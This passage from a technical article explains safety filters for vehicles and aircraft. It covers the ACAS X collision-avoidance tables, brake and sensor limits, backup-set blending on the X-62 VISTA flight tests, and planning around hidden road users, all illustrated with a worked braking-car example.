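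The certified rate allows one failure in about 127 encounters. The real failure rate would probably be lower because most pedestrians are not trying to cause a crash, but the certificate covers only the simulated opponent and the sampled distribution of starting situations. Hu also assumes that the filter's actions don't change the distribution of encounters, an assumption that fails when people react to the car.

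### Aircraft collision avoidance

Airliners instead use a fixed model of how other aircraft move and do not try to infer what a particular pilot intends. The current system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows hand-written rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines. If they pass too close, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest advisory in that direction that provides enough separation.

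Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and the pilots follow its advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. TCAS also produces many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, and its rules are hard to change because they interact.

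#### How the ACAS X table is computed

ACAS X replaces the rules with the lookup table described in the first section. For climbs and descents, the table covers five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The last variable summarizes all the horizontal geometry, which keeps the table manageable. The model assumes that the intruder accelerates up or down at random and that pilots take a random time to respond. It assigns a large penalty to a collision and a small one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The computation works backwards from the moment of conflict and scores each action by the average penalty for everything that follows.

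Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 5 to an advisory. If silence leaves a 0.04% chance of collision, its average penalty is 4. If a climb would reduce that chance to 0.01%, its average penalty is 6: 1 for the remaining risk and 5 for the advisory. The system therefore stays silent, even though a climb would reduce the risk. If silence left a 0.1% chance, its average penalty would be 10, and the system would order the climb. It also stays silent when no manoeuvre could prevent a collision, because an advisory would only add to the penalty.

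In flight, the system assigns probabilities to the intruder's possible positions because its sensors are imprecise. It looks up each advisory's score in each possible state, weights the scores by probability and issues the advisory with the best average.

If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses its advisory first and sends the other a restriction, such as "do not climb". The second aircraft then chooses the best advisory that the restriction allows. ACAS X uses the same scheme as TCAS, so aircraft with either system can coordinate with each other. Coordinating turns is more complicated because two aircraft meeting head-on should turn the same way, for example both to the right, but when one is overtaking the other they should turn in opposite directions. ACAS Xu, a version for uncrewed aircraft, uses a separate table to look up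 the right message.

#### How engineers tested it

Engineers evaluate these systems on simulated encounters drawn from statistical models of real traffic. The models behind ACAS X used nine months of radar data from across the United States. The main measure is the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports results for a development version of ACAS Xa, the variant meant for airliners. In the largest set, with 75 million encounters, the probability was 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS and 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS Xa, a 17% reduction. In a more dangerous set of 100,000 encounters, the reduction was 54%. In a separate set, ACAS Xa issued about half as many alerts as TCAS.

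The same paper describes a search for the failures that remained. A learning program controlled the pilots' manoeuvres and searched for the most probable way to cause a near-collision. It found a near-collision in 18 of the 100 encounters, which the researchers had chosen as likely to be dangerous. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb started from below the other aircraft. Katz and colleagues add that the developers flew 279 scripted encounters and then tested the system for nine months in ordinary operations.

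ACAS X therefore acts deterministically, but the evidence for its safety is statistical. The 17% is an average over a model of traffic, so it can change if pilots behave differently or traffic patterns change, even though every entry in the table stays the same.

#### The uncrewed versions

On an airliner, ACAS X only advises the pilot, but on an uncrewed aircraft it can send the manoeuvre straight to the autopilot, which makes it a full safety filter. ACAS Xu is for larger uncrewed aircraft, ACAS sXu for small drones, and ACAS Xr for rotorcraft. Many of these aircraft can't climb as fast as an airliner, so they also need to turn to avoid collisions. According to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), the table for turns has seven variables and five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or none.

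These versions were still in testing in 2026. In April, Reliable Robotics said it had finished flight tests of an ACAS X-based system around a Californian airport for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was still finalising its certification standards. In June, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Vigilant Aerospace tests FlightHorizon PILOT Detect-and-Avoid system* described drone flights in which ACAS X algorithms generated avoidance commands automatically. In October, the FAA awarded $12 million for 19 drone projects, some on detecting and avoiding other aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Awards $12 Million for BVLOS Drone Research*. The FAA had proposed rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight but had not yet finalised them.

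## Limits of brakes, tyres and control surfaces

A filter's proof is about how the machine moves, but the filter only sends commands, so every proof so far assumes something about how the hardware carries them out. If a proof depends on braking at 6 m/s² and the car can't brake that hard, the proof doesn't apply to that car.

Suppose rain has cut the braking available to the car in the running example from 6 to 4 m/s². The car now needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, but the filter still uses the old figure and computes a margin of 6.7 m when the car is 40 m from the obstacle. Even if the filter applied full braking there, the car would hit the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. The switching filter lets the car continue until it is 34 m away, which raises the impact speed to 11.3 m/s. The filter could detect the error once the car is braking, because h would fall when it should stay constant, but by then the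 car is already braking as hard as it can.

### Maximum force

Tyres usually limit braking, and they share their grip between braking and cornering. If the tyres can supply 6 m/s² in total, a car cornering at 4 m/s² has √(36 − 16), or about 4.5 m/s², left for braking. It then needs 44.7 m to stop from 20 m/s. A filter that limits braking and steering separately can approve a combination that the tyres can't deliver. Aircraft have a similar problem because the force from a control surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so the same deflection produces a quarter of the force at half the speed.

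A filter that always assumes a wet road brakes too early on dry ones. The vehicle can instead estimate friction while driving and update the deceleration the filter assumes, using the low end of the estimated friction range.

Friction is hard to estimate accurately before an emergency, because gentle driving uses little of the available grip and the wheels then turn in much the same way on wet and dry asphalt. The estimate also describes the road the tyres have already crossed, but the car must stop on the next 40 m, which may include ice. Friction estimation can make the filter less cautious on good roads, but the guarantee still depends on an assumed minimum friction for the road ahead.

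### Rate, lag and delay

Brakes that can deliver the full 6 m/s² take time to reach it. With a *delay*, the force doesn't change for a fixed time after the command. With a *rate limit*, the force starts to change immediately, but its rate of change is capped. With a *lag*, the force closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to its commanded value in each interval, about 63% per *time constant*. The table shows the effect of each on a car travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road.

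| Brakes | Stopping distance | Margin at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 33.3 m | 6.7 m |
| Deceleration builds up at 20 m/s³ | 36.3 m | 3.7 m |
| Lag with a time constant of 0.3 s | 39.1 m | 0.9 m |
| Delay of 0.3 s | 39.3 m | 0.7 m |
| Both the lag and the delay | 45.1 m | −5.1 m |

The delay alone uses 6 m of the 6.7 m margin. If a switching filter does not account for the delay, it commands full braking 34 m from the obstacle, the car travels another 6 m before it starts to slow, and the car hits the obstacle at 8 m/s.

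Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) correct for this by prediction in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*. The filter stores the commands it has sent that have not yet taken effect, simulates them from the measured state, and applies the barrier condition to the predicted state. At 40 m, with three commands to hold speed yet to reach the brakes, the predicted state is 34 m at 20 m/s. The next command will take effect in that state, so the theory for systems without delay applies from then on.

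The prediction's accuracy depends on the model and the assumed delay. If the actual delay is 0.4 seconds, the car will be 2 m closer than predicted. Kiss and colleagues treat such errors as a disturbance and tighten the barrier condition, most strongly near the edge of the safe set. The guarantee then holds as long as the effect of the errors stays within a known bound.

### Control frequency

A digital filter checks the state at intervals and holds its command in between, so a condition that is true at one check can become false before the next. For example, the barrier filter with α = 3 allows a car travelling at 20 m/s to hold its speed when it is 40 m from an obstacle. If the filter ran only twice a second, the car would cover 10 m before the next check and would then be 30 m from the obstacle, too close to stop in time.

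The earlier rule that α must be below 1/Δt excludes this case, but it assumes that h keeps falling at the same rate throughout the cycle. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, allow for changes in that rate. For the simple barrier used here, their condition is

dh/dt ≥ −h(1 − e^(−αΔt))/Δt + ½MΔt,

where M is the largest value that the second derivative of h can reach during the cycle, ignoring its sign. As Δt shrinks to zero, this becomes the ordinary barrier condition. For a car that can brake at 6 m/s² and accelerate at 3, M is 4.5 m/s². With α = 3 and two checks a second, the filter now requires braking at 3.2 m/s² or harder at 40 m, and half a second later the car still has a margin of 2.2 m.

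Once h falls below about 70 cm, the extra term makes the condition require h to rise, but even full braking can only keep h constant. No command then satisfies the condition, so the filter needs a fallback. If the filter runs 100 times a second, this happens only when h is below 1 cm. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) uses a similar margin, and its guarantee between checks also applies only when the optimisation has a solution at the check.

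Gurriet (2020), in *Applied Safety Critical Control*, tested both kinds of mismatch on a simple physical vehicle. He varied its mass and control-loop frequency to find out when the filter still kept it safe.

### Computing time

The time a filter spends computing adds to the delay. The parking filter of Jun and Joa needed about 80 milliseconds per cycle, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 1.6 m. A designer can allow for a known computing time, but many optimisation programs repeat a calculation until the error is small enough, so the designer cannot know in advance how long they will take.

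*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) describes a method with a fixed maximum number of steps for filters with one barrier condition and separate limits on each *actuator* (a brake, motor or control surface). The method starts from the proposed command and spreads the necessary correction over the actuators, giving more to those that have more effect or a smaller penalty for moving. If an actuator reaches its limit, it stays there and the others make up the rest. With n actuators, this takes at most n rounds if the proposal is within the limits.

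For 32 actuators, a version that also handles proposals outside the limits took a median of 0.05 milliseconds, compared with about 0.5 milliseconds for two standard solvers. Autenrieb and colleagues point out that these MATLAB timings don't establish a worst-case time for flight hardware.

In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan ran a more demanding filter on small computers on board two drones. The filter computed a forward-reachable set over eight variables in under 5 milliseconds and solved the optimisation in under 1 millisecond, fast enough for 100 updates a second.

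### When no command is permitted

A filter can be able to meet each of its limits separately but have no command that meets them all. Suppose the car is 40 m away at 20 m/s and is accelerating at 1 m/s². The barrier filter with α = 1 requires braking at 4 m/s² or harder. If the acceleration can change by at most 20 m/s³, it can change by only 2 m/s² in one cycle, so the hardest braking available is 1 m/s², which is too weak to meet the barrier condition.

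In this state, the car can still stop 3.7 m from the obstacle if it brakes as hard as the rate limit allows on every cycle. But the filter has no approved command to send, and its proof depends on always having one. Two safety rules can also conflict, for example if an obstacle requires braking at 4 m/s² or harder and a lorry close behind makes anything above 3 m/s² unsafe.

Autenrieb and colleagues give an exact test for a single barrier condition. The condition has the form

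a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ ≥ b,

where each u is an actuator's command and each a is its effect on the barrier. The test sets every actuator to whichever of its limits contributes most. If the sum is still below b, no permitted command exists, and otherwise at least one does. A rate limit only narrows the range that each actuator can reach in the next cycle, so the same test covers it.

The test matters because a general solver can fail for numerical reasons even when a safe command exists. On 1,920 random problems that had a solution, one of the standard solvers failed seven times, always when the actuators were close to their limits. Such problems are most likely in an emergency. The new method solved all 1,920 and correctly rejected another 640 that had no solution. Rounding errors can still make a borderline case undecidable, so Autenrieb and colleagues add a stricter check that classifies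 each case as feasible, infeasible or unresolved.

They also simulated an aircraft with four control surfaces and a limit on its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle is too large. Each surface could deflect by up to 0.5 radians and move at up to 2 radians per second, so it needed a quarter of a second to move from neutral to its limit. The controller's target was 22.3°, well above the limit of 13.8°. The aircraft reached 23.6° without the filter, but stayed within the limit at every recorded step when the filter was on. All 2,200 optimisation problems had a solution, but this simulation doesn't prove that they always will, or that the angle stays within the limit between steps.

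A test of the current state can also come too late, as it does for the accelerating car. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check a whole region of states in advance for machines with linear models. Its conditions also identify conflicts that a designer can't remove by retuning the last of the constants that play the role of α.

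### Barriers that include the actuator

Kiss and colleagues avoid some of these conflicts by treating the current command as part of the state. The filter then sets how fast the acceleration changes, rather than the acceleration itself. The brake limit becomes a second barrier, u + 6 ≥ 0, which slows the change as the command approaches full braking.

The two barriers can still conflict. If the first requires the acceleration to fall by at least 10 m/s² per second and the second allows it to fall by at most 5, the filter has no solution. Kiss and colleagues derive a formula that shows when this happens. With several actuators, two conditions that can each be met alone can conflict only if they push the command in exactly opposite directions. If the formula shows no conflict in any state that the machine can reach, the filter will always have a solution.

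Another version aims at smooth commands. When the barrier filter turns a proposal of +1 m/s² into −4, the command jumps by 5 m/s² in one cycle, and real brakes can't follow. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Ensuring Safe and Smooth Control in Safety-Critical Systems*, pass the command through a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes:

du/dt = (ν − u)/τ.

Here u is the command that reaches the machine, ν is the value the optimisation chooses, and τ sets the amount of smoothing. Smoothing a safe command afterwards could make it unsafe, because the brakes would come on later. The method therefore includes the smoothing in the model and applies a second barrier condition to ν, so that the smoothed command still satisfies the first. The smoothing has the same formula as a lag, so a designer can also use this construction for brakes that respond slowly.

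In a simulation, a wheeled vehicle had to steer round a circular obstacle. A larger τ generally gave smoother commands, and the vehicle stayed safe. The more obvious approach, adding a penalty for changes in the command, hardly made the commands smoother. When the vehicle started out pointing only 15° away from the obstacle's centre, the optimisation with the penalty reached a point where no permitted command was left. The penalty itself doesn't forbid any command, so the vehicle probably turned too gently at first and came too close. The smoothed filter found a solution in that case, but its proof assumes that a suitable ν always exists.

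### Backup sets

The methods above start with a barrier and then check whether the hardware can satisfy it. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls this check notoriously difficult for nonlinear machines with tight limits on their commands. The backup-set method starts with a manoeuvre that the hardware can perform and builds the barrier from it. It works like model predictive shielding, but it produces a margin as well as a yes-or-no answer.

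1. The designer chooses a small safe set, here called the *backup set*, which plays the part of the terminal set.
2. The designer fixes a fallback policy that reaches this set using only commands that the hardware can deliver.
3. On every cycle, the filter simulates the fallback from the present state for T seconds and tracks a function h that is negative in the failure set. For the car, h can simply be the distance to the obstacle, even though that is not a valid barrier.

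The margin of the present state is

h_I(x) = min{ smallest h along the simulated path, h_b at its end },

where h_b is a function that is zero or more in the backup set. The states where h_I is zero or more form a safe set that is usually much larger than the backup set.

This method needs no new theory or stopping-distance formula to handle rate limits and lag, because the designer only has to include them in the simulation. If the simulated brakes have a lag of 0.3 seconds, the simulated car stops 0.9 m from the obstacle, as in the table above. If they can slow the car at only 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle, and the margin is negative. The result still depends on the simulated brakes matching the real ones.

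Llanes and colleagues extend the method to handle disturbances. Their filter computes a box containing every state the two drones could reach under the fallback, and requires the whole box to lie inside the backup set at some moment within the horizon. If the optimisation has no solution, the filter applies the fallback.

### Blending by margin

Once the filter has a margin, it can use it to decide how much of the fallback to mix in:

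u = (1 − λ)u_task + λu_fallback, with λ = exp(−β max(0, h_I)).

The blend has the same form as AutoSafe's, and λ again rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, but here λ depends on a simulated manoeuvre. Suppose β is 0.5 per metre, the network outputs a command to hold speed, and the fallback is full braking.

| Margin | λ | Blended command |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 m | 0.04 | brake at 0.2 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0.37 | brake at 2.2 m/s² |
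| 0.5 m | 0.78 | brake at 4.7 m/s² |
| 0 m | 1 | brake at 6 m/s² |

A smaller β makes the fallback start earlier and more gently. At β = 0.1, the car already brakes at 3.1 m/s² when the margin is 6.7 m.

If each actuator can deliver both the proposed command and the fallback's, it can also deliver any blend of the two, so the filter always has a permitted command. The filter also doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem. The safety proof relies only on the fallback having full control at the edge and on the filter updating λ continuously. A filter that updates λ in steps needs an extra margin.

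### The VISTA flight tests

In September 2024, a blended filter of this kind flew on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified to test new control software. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues published the results in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (March 2026). They call the filter Guardrails, and as far as they know, this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Singletary runs a company that develops such filters into products.

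#### Model and fallback

The filter's model of the aircraft has eight state variables: the roll, pitch and yaw angles, the north and east positions, the altitude, the roll rate and the load factor. The load factor is the force that the pilot feels, in multiples of gravity (g). The filter commands roll rate and load factor, and in the model the aircraft follows each command with a simple lag. The model treats the aircraft as a point that always flies in the direction of its nose. It has no equation for airspeed and leaves out wind.

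The fallback is a 180° turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a *geofence*, the boundary of a permitted area, without bringing it closer to an altitude limit. In a steady level turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the load factor is 1/cos φ and the radius is V²/(g tan φ). At 200 m/s, for example, a 45° bank gives a load factor of 1.4 and a radius of 4.1 km, while a 60° bank gives a load factor of 2 and a radius of 2.4 km. A gentler fallback makes the filter act further from the geofence, just as gentle braking does for the car.

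#### Results

The tests took place between 9 and 20 September with the Air Force's Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. They covered 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. The table describes the six tests that Singletary and colleagues report in detail.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than 4 g | Load factor went slightly over the limit |
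| 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | Aircraft stayed within both limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at the fence, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | Aircraft turned and flew parallel to the fence |
| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once with the nose about 5° down | Aircraft banked to about 60° and pulled up |
| Geofence, altitude and g | Attacked the fence twice, the second time while descending to the floor | Aircraft stayed clear of both, and the filter held the commanded pull-up to 4 g |
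| Geofence, floor and g | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | Aircraft respected the fence and floor, but load factor went slightly over the limit |

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. The aircraft never crossed a geofence or an altitude limit, but it exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g. The filter enforced that limit by capping the commanded load factor at 4 g. This is enough in the model, which treats the response as a simple lag that approaches its target without passing it. The real aircraft has a more complicated response and overshot. A lower cap would probably have prevented this, as would a more detailed actuator model with a barrier on the load factor itself. The overshoots were harmless in these tests, but they show that a limit guaranteed in the model can be exceeded in flight.

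The aircraft also bobbed up and down slightly when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. As it neared the limit, λ rose and the fallback pushed it away. The margin then grew, λ fell, and the pilot's command brought the aircraft back. A blending function that gives the fallback more weight near the limit would reduce the oscillation, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some control there, and λ never reached 1 in the altitude test. The filter also began to act quite far from the altitude floor, which they attribute to the choice of fallback and blending function.

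For a network, a designer could set the blend more strictly. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) offers another remedy. Its filter computes the smallest λ that satisfies barrier conditions along the simulated fallback path, instead of reading λ off a fixed curve. The paper tests this on a simulated aircraft flying at 200 m/s, whose controller kept steering it towards a geofence. The aircraft rocked from side to side with the fixed curve but flew smoothly along the fence with the computed λ.

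The smoother flight takes more computation. With eight state variables, the computer must simulate eight equations for the fixed curve. The new method needs 24, because it must also work out how the proposed command and the fallback would each shift the simulated path. A full optimisation over all commands needs 72. The new method needs fewer because it considers only mixtures of two commands, so it can miss a better command, such as rolling harder while pulling less.

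#### What the flights leave open

The aircraft crossed no fence or altitude limit in fourteen test points, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19%. A network can change its commands on every cycle, which the pilot's attacks did not test. The pilot could also take over at any time, and ended one of the tests that way. The aircraft loses a lot of speed in some manoeuvres, which the model doesn't predict. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

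Wind could matter more than any of these. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60°, an aircraft flying straight at a fence needs about 18 seconds to turn parallel to it. A steady wind of 20 m/s towards the fence would carry it roughly 370 m further than the model predicts. The filter starts a new simulation from the measured position on every cycle, so it would account for the drift so far, but close to the fence the aircraft could then cross it even with the full fallback. To guarantee safety in wind, the designer would have to assume a maximum wind speed and simulate the turn for every wind up to that limit, as Llanes and colleagues do for the disturbances on their drones.

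## Limits of sensors

A filter works from an estimate of the car's state, which software computes from cameras, radar and other sensors. The filter's safety proof holds for the real car only if that estimate is close enough to the true state.

Suppose the sensors in the running example measure the car's distance to the obstacle as 40 m and its speed as 20 m/s, with errors of up to 2 m and 0.5 m/s. In the worst case, the car is 38 m away and travelling at 20.5 m/s. It needs 35.0 m to stop, so its margin is 3.0 m instead of 6.7 m. A switching filter that ignores the errors brakes when the estimated distance is 34 m. In the same worst case, the true distance is then 32 m, and the car would hit the obstacle at 6 m/s.

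The filter can instead track every state that the measurements allow, and pass a command only if the fallback would work from all of them. On a straight road the nearest, fastest state is always the worst, so the filter has to check only that one, and it brakes at an estimated 38 m. Hsu and colleagues state their general theorem for such sets of possible states. A set counts as a failure if it contains any failure state, and the same induction then applies.

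### Barriers with room for error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, build the error into the barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh + ε(A + B‖u‖).

The filter computes h and its rate of change at the estimated state. Here ε is the largest possible error in the estimate, and A and B describe how sharply the terms of the condition can change between neighbouring states. The extra term grows with the size of the command because the command's effect also depends on the uncertain state. When ε is zero, the formula becomes the ordinary barrier condition.

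At 40 m and 20 m/s with α = 1, the ordinary condition requires braking of at least 4.0 m/s². Checking that condition at every state within the error bounds raises the requirement to 5.1 m/s². The formula requires 7.6 m/s², which exceeds the brakes' limit of 6 m/s², because it merges both errors into one number and treats them as always combining in the worst way. Dean and colleagues derive the largest error at which their condition still has a solution, but they assume that commands can have any strength. With the braking limit, the car in this state could tolerate little more than half the error.

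One simulation subtracted 0.2 radians from the measured pitch angle of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. The Segway left its safe set under an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it under a measurement-robust one. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combined the measurement-robust filter with backup sets and ran it on a real Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

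Other filters look for a single command that is safe in every possible state. They can get stuck in front of an obstacle, like the car in fog in the section on shields, because no single turn suits every possible position. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) proposes a compromise. Its filter uses the worst possible state to calculate how h would change without any command, but the estimated state to calculate the effect of a command. This lets it steer to one side of the obstacle. A quick calculation can often confirm that the chosen command is safe in every possible state. Rober, Jia and How also trained a network to imitate this filter and tuned it on simulated runs. The network is faster than the filter but lacks the guarantee.

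The filters were tested on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, which had to fly around an obstacle with a radius of 25 cm. The table shows the results of 1,000 flights per filter, with position errors of up to 0.3 m.

| Filter | Collisions | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 0.5 ms |
| Earlier barrier with an adaptive margin | 15.7% | 0% | 0.5 ms |
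| One command for all possible states | 0% | 2.0% | 45.3 ms |
| Compromise of Rober and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 2.3 ms |
| Network trained to imitate it | 0% | 0% | 0.6 ms |

A four-legged robot had to walk past two obstacles using only its own motion sensors, which underestimated the distance it had covered by up to 18%. The researchers also shifted its estimated position 15 cm to one side. The robot avoided the obstacles in 7 of 10 trials with an ordinary barrier function and in all 10 with the trained network. Ten trials are too few to tell reliably whether the network is better. The researchers had also set the network's error bound to cover the drift and shift they knew about, an advantage that a car on a new road would lack.

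### When a neural network does the perceiving

All these methods need a valid bound ε on the sensor's error. Engineers can test a wheel-speed sensor over its whole range, but a camera can produce far more images than anyone could test. Dean and colleagues point out that machine learning research mostly studies average error, while a safety proof needs a bound at every state. A network whose distance estimates are off by 30 cm on average may still be off by 10 m on one image in 1,000, which at ten images a second is once every 100 seconds on average.

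They propose a bound that depends on the training data:

error ≤ Lγ + σ/√N.

N is the number of training images recorded within a distance γ of the present state, L limits how fast the error can grow with distance from those images, and σ reflects the noise in the training labels. If Lγ is 1 m and σ is 4 m, 16 nearby images give a bound of 2 m, and 64 give a bound of 1.5 m. Engineers therefore have to collect data throughout the safe set, and most densely where the barrier allows the least error.

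This bound comes from the theory of simpler regression models, and it assumes that the state alone determines the image. On a real road, the image also depends on the light, the rain and the colour of the obstacle, so thousands of images at the right distance and speed may not help with a white lorry against a bright sky. Even in a simulation with fixed scenery, the error can exceed the assumed bound. Dean and colleagues set the bound ε to 0.2 for a Segway that used a model trained on 800 images, and the largest error was 0.201. The Segway stayed safe, but the theorem no longer guaranteed its safety.

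A network can also miss an object completely, which leaves no distance estimate to put an error margin around. For cameras on open roads, the realistic option is a statistical bound, such as one from conformal prediction, so the filter's guarantee becomes probabilistic.

Designers can make the proof depend less on perception. Hsu and colleagues describe a filter for a robot in an unmapped place, which passes a command only if the robot could still brake to a stop inside space that its sensors have confirmed as free. The perception software doesn't have to recognise any obstacle. It may overlook free space, which only slows the robot, but it must never mark occupied space as free. If nothing in the surroundings moves, new observations can only add to the free space, so a stop that was safe when the filter approved it remains safe.

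### Hidden road users

On a bend where the driver can see only 15 m of road, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop for a fallen tree only if it is travelling at 13.4 m/s or less. If the road has a single lane and an oncoming car may be just out of sight, each car has to stop within half the visible distance, which limits both to 9.5 m/s. At a junction the limit can be lower still, because a hidden car may have right of way and not brake.

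*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions in 2023 and 2024 in which another vehicle blocked the view of a driverless Waymo car. In San Francisco, a bus hid a car in one collision and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in another. In Phoenix, an SUV hid a car that was turning left. The injuries were minor, and Waymo did not assign blame in its reports to the regulator.

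A filter can guard against hidden traffic by assuming it is there. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) places an imaginary vehicle wherever a relevant lane emerges from a hidden area. Its speed can be anything from zero to 110% of the speed limit, and its heading can vary by 22.5° to either side. The software computes everywhere this vehicle could go in the next few seconds, and the car may proceed only if its planned path and emergency stop avoid that area. Each lane needs only one imaginary vehicle, at the edge of the view, because it covers any vehicles further back.

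In one simulation, a car approached a main road at 9 m/s while a container hid the traffic from one side. When the software did not assume an imaginary vehicle in the hidden area, the car detected the real one too late to avoid a crash by braking. When the software did assume one, the car slowed to about 2.4 m/s before its sensors had a view along the road, then stopped to give way. A hidden vehicle travelling 10% over the 14 m/s speed limit could cover about 35 m during the 2.25 seconds that the software looked ahead.

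This method ignores what the sensors saw earlier. If they saw that a stretch of lane was empty just before a passing lorry hid it, a car travelling at 15 m/s can have entered only the first 15 m one second later. Nyberg and colleagues' planner uses such earlier observations to track where hidden road users could be. It also plans simultaneously for the case where somebody appears and the case where nobody does. It guarantees that the autonomous vehicle avoids hidden road users who obey the rules, provided that its sensors correctly detect everything in direct view.

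#### A game with a hidden opponent

The possible positions of a hypothetical hidden vehicle spread out quickly, so a car that has to avoid all of them for several seconds may never enter a junction. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021) accounts for the car's ability to react once it sees the other vehicle, and models the problem as a pursuit game with two phases. At first, the pursuer can see the car but is hidden from it, so the car has to commit to a path without knowing where the pursuer is. The second phase begins when the pursuer comes into view and the car can respond to its movements.

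The analysis starts with the second phase. The *danger zone* contains every position and speed from which the pursuer could force a collision even if the car saw it and reacted perfectly. The *hidden set* contains every position and speed the pursuer could have reached without the car seeing it. Zhang and Fisac prove that a path is safe if and only if these two sets never overlap, which means the car must always see the pursuer before the pursuer can force a collision.

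Suppose a car approaches a junction at 10 m/s and can stop in 8.3 m. While it is further away than that, it can stop for anyone who appears, so the danger zone is empty. At 8.3 m it has to either stop or continue. If the junction is 6 m wide and the car is 4.5 m long, the car needs 1.9 seconds to get clear at its present speed. Traffic on the other road moves at up to 15 m/s, so the car may continue if it can see that the last 28 m of that road before the junction are empty. It doesn't have to avoid everywhere a hidden vehicle might be three or four seconds later.

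In a driving simulator, this method got a car through a junction partly hidden by parked trucks, whereas a car that had to avoid every possible position of a hidden vehicle always stopped and stayed there. To overtake a truck, the car first dropped back and moved towards the other lane for a better view. It then overtook if an oncoming car appeared late and returned to its lane if one appeared early. The simulator gave the planner the exact positions of all visible vehicles. The planner applies the game to only one hidden vehicle at a time and treats any others in the older, more cautious way.

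### Lost, faulty and attacked sensors

If a sensor stops working, the set of possible states grows until a new measurement arrives. Suppose the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s². After half a second without data, its speed may be 4 m/s lower than last measured. Hsu and colleagues describe methods that prepare for this with an "eyes-closed" fallback, which works without further observations. Full braking in a straight line is one such fallback, because the car in the running example can stop within 33.3 m without a camera. Swerving into another lane is a poor fallback, because the car must see the lane to stay in it.

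A sensor that sends plausible but false data is more dangerous than one that sends nothing. With two sensors, a filter can tell that they disagree but not which one is wrong. If at most one of three sensors is faulty, the middle reading is safe to use because it is either a good reading or lies between two good ones.

The same reasoning applies to deliberate attacks, but the designer can't rely on statistics of past errors, because an attacker chooses the error. The designer has to assume a limit on how many sensors an attacker can corrupt. An attacker can also exploit a neural network directly by making small changes to an image that cause large errors. Rober and colleagues note that early filters against false sensor signals applied only to linear systems, whose equations are much simpler than those of a car in traffic.

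A filter with only two distance sensors could always use the shorter reading. An overestimate from one sensor would then do no harm, but an underestimate, whether caused by a fault or an attack, could stop the car on a motorway.

### More caution in unfamiliar conditions

A filter can't always detect when its assumptions have failed. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (October 2026) proposed using the task policy's confidence as a warning sign. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the sensor readings that the policy usually receives. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar readings less accurately, so a large reconstruction error indicates low confidence.

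The confidence sets how much of the safety margin the filter lets the policy use. The filter requires

h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γh(now),

so h can shrink by at most a share γ per step. With full confidence γ is 0.55, and with none it is 0.08. Every setting is safe while the filter's model is right, so changing γ does not weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong, a smaller γ leaves more room for the error.

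The tests used a simulated racing car on tracks with sharper corners than those its learned controller had trained on. The filter assumed normal grip, but in half the tests the tyres had much less, and the filter had no information about the change. Each entry in the table covers 60 laps.

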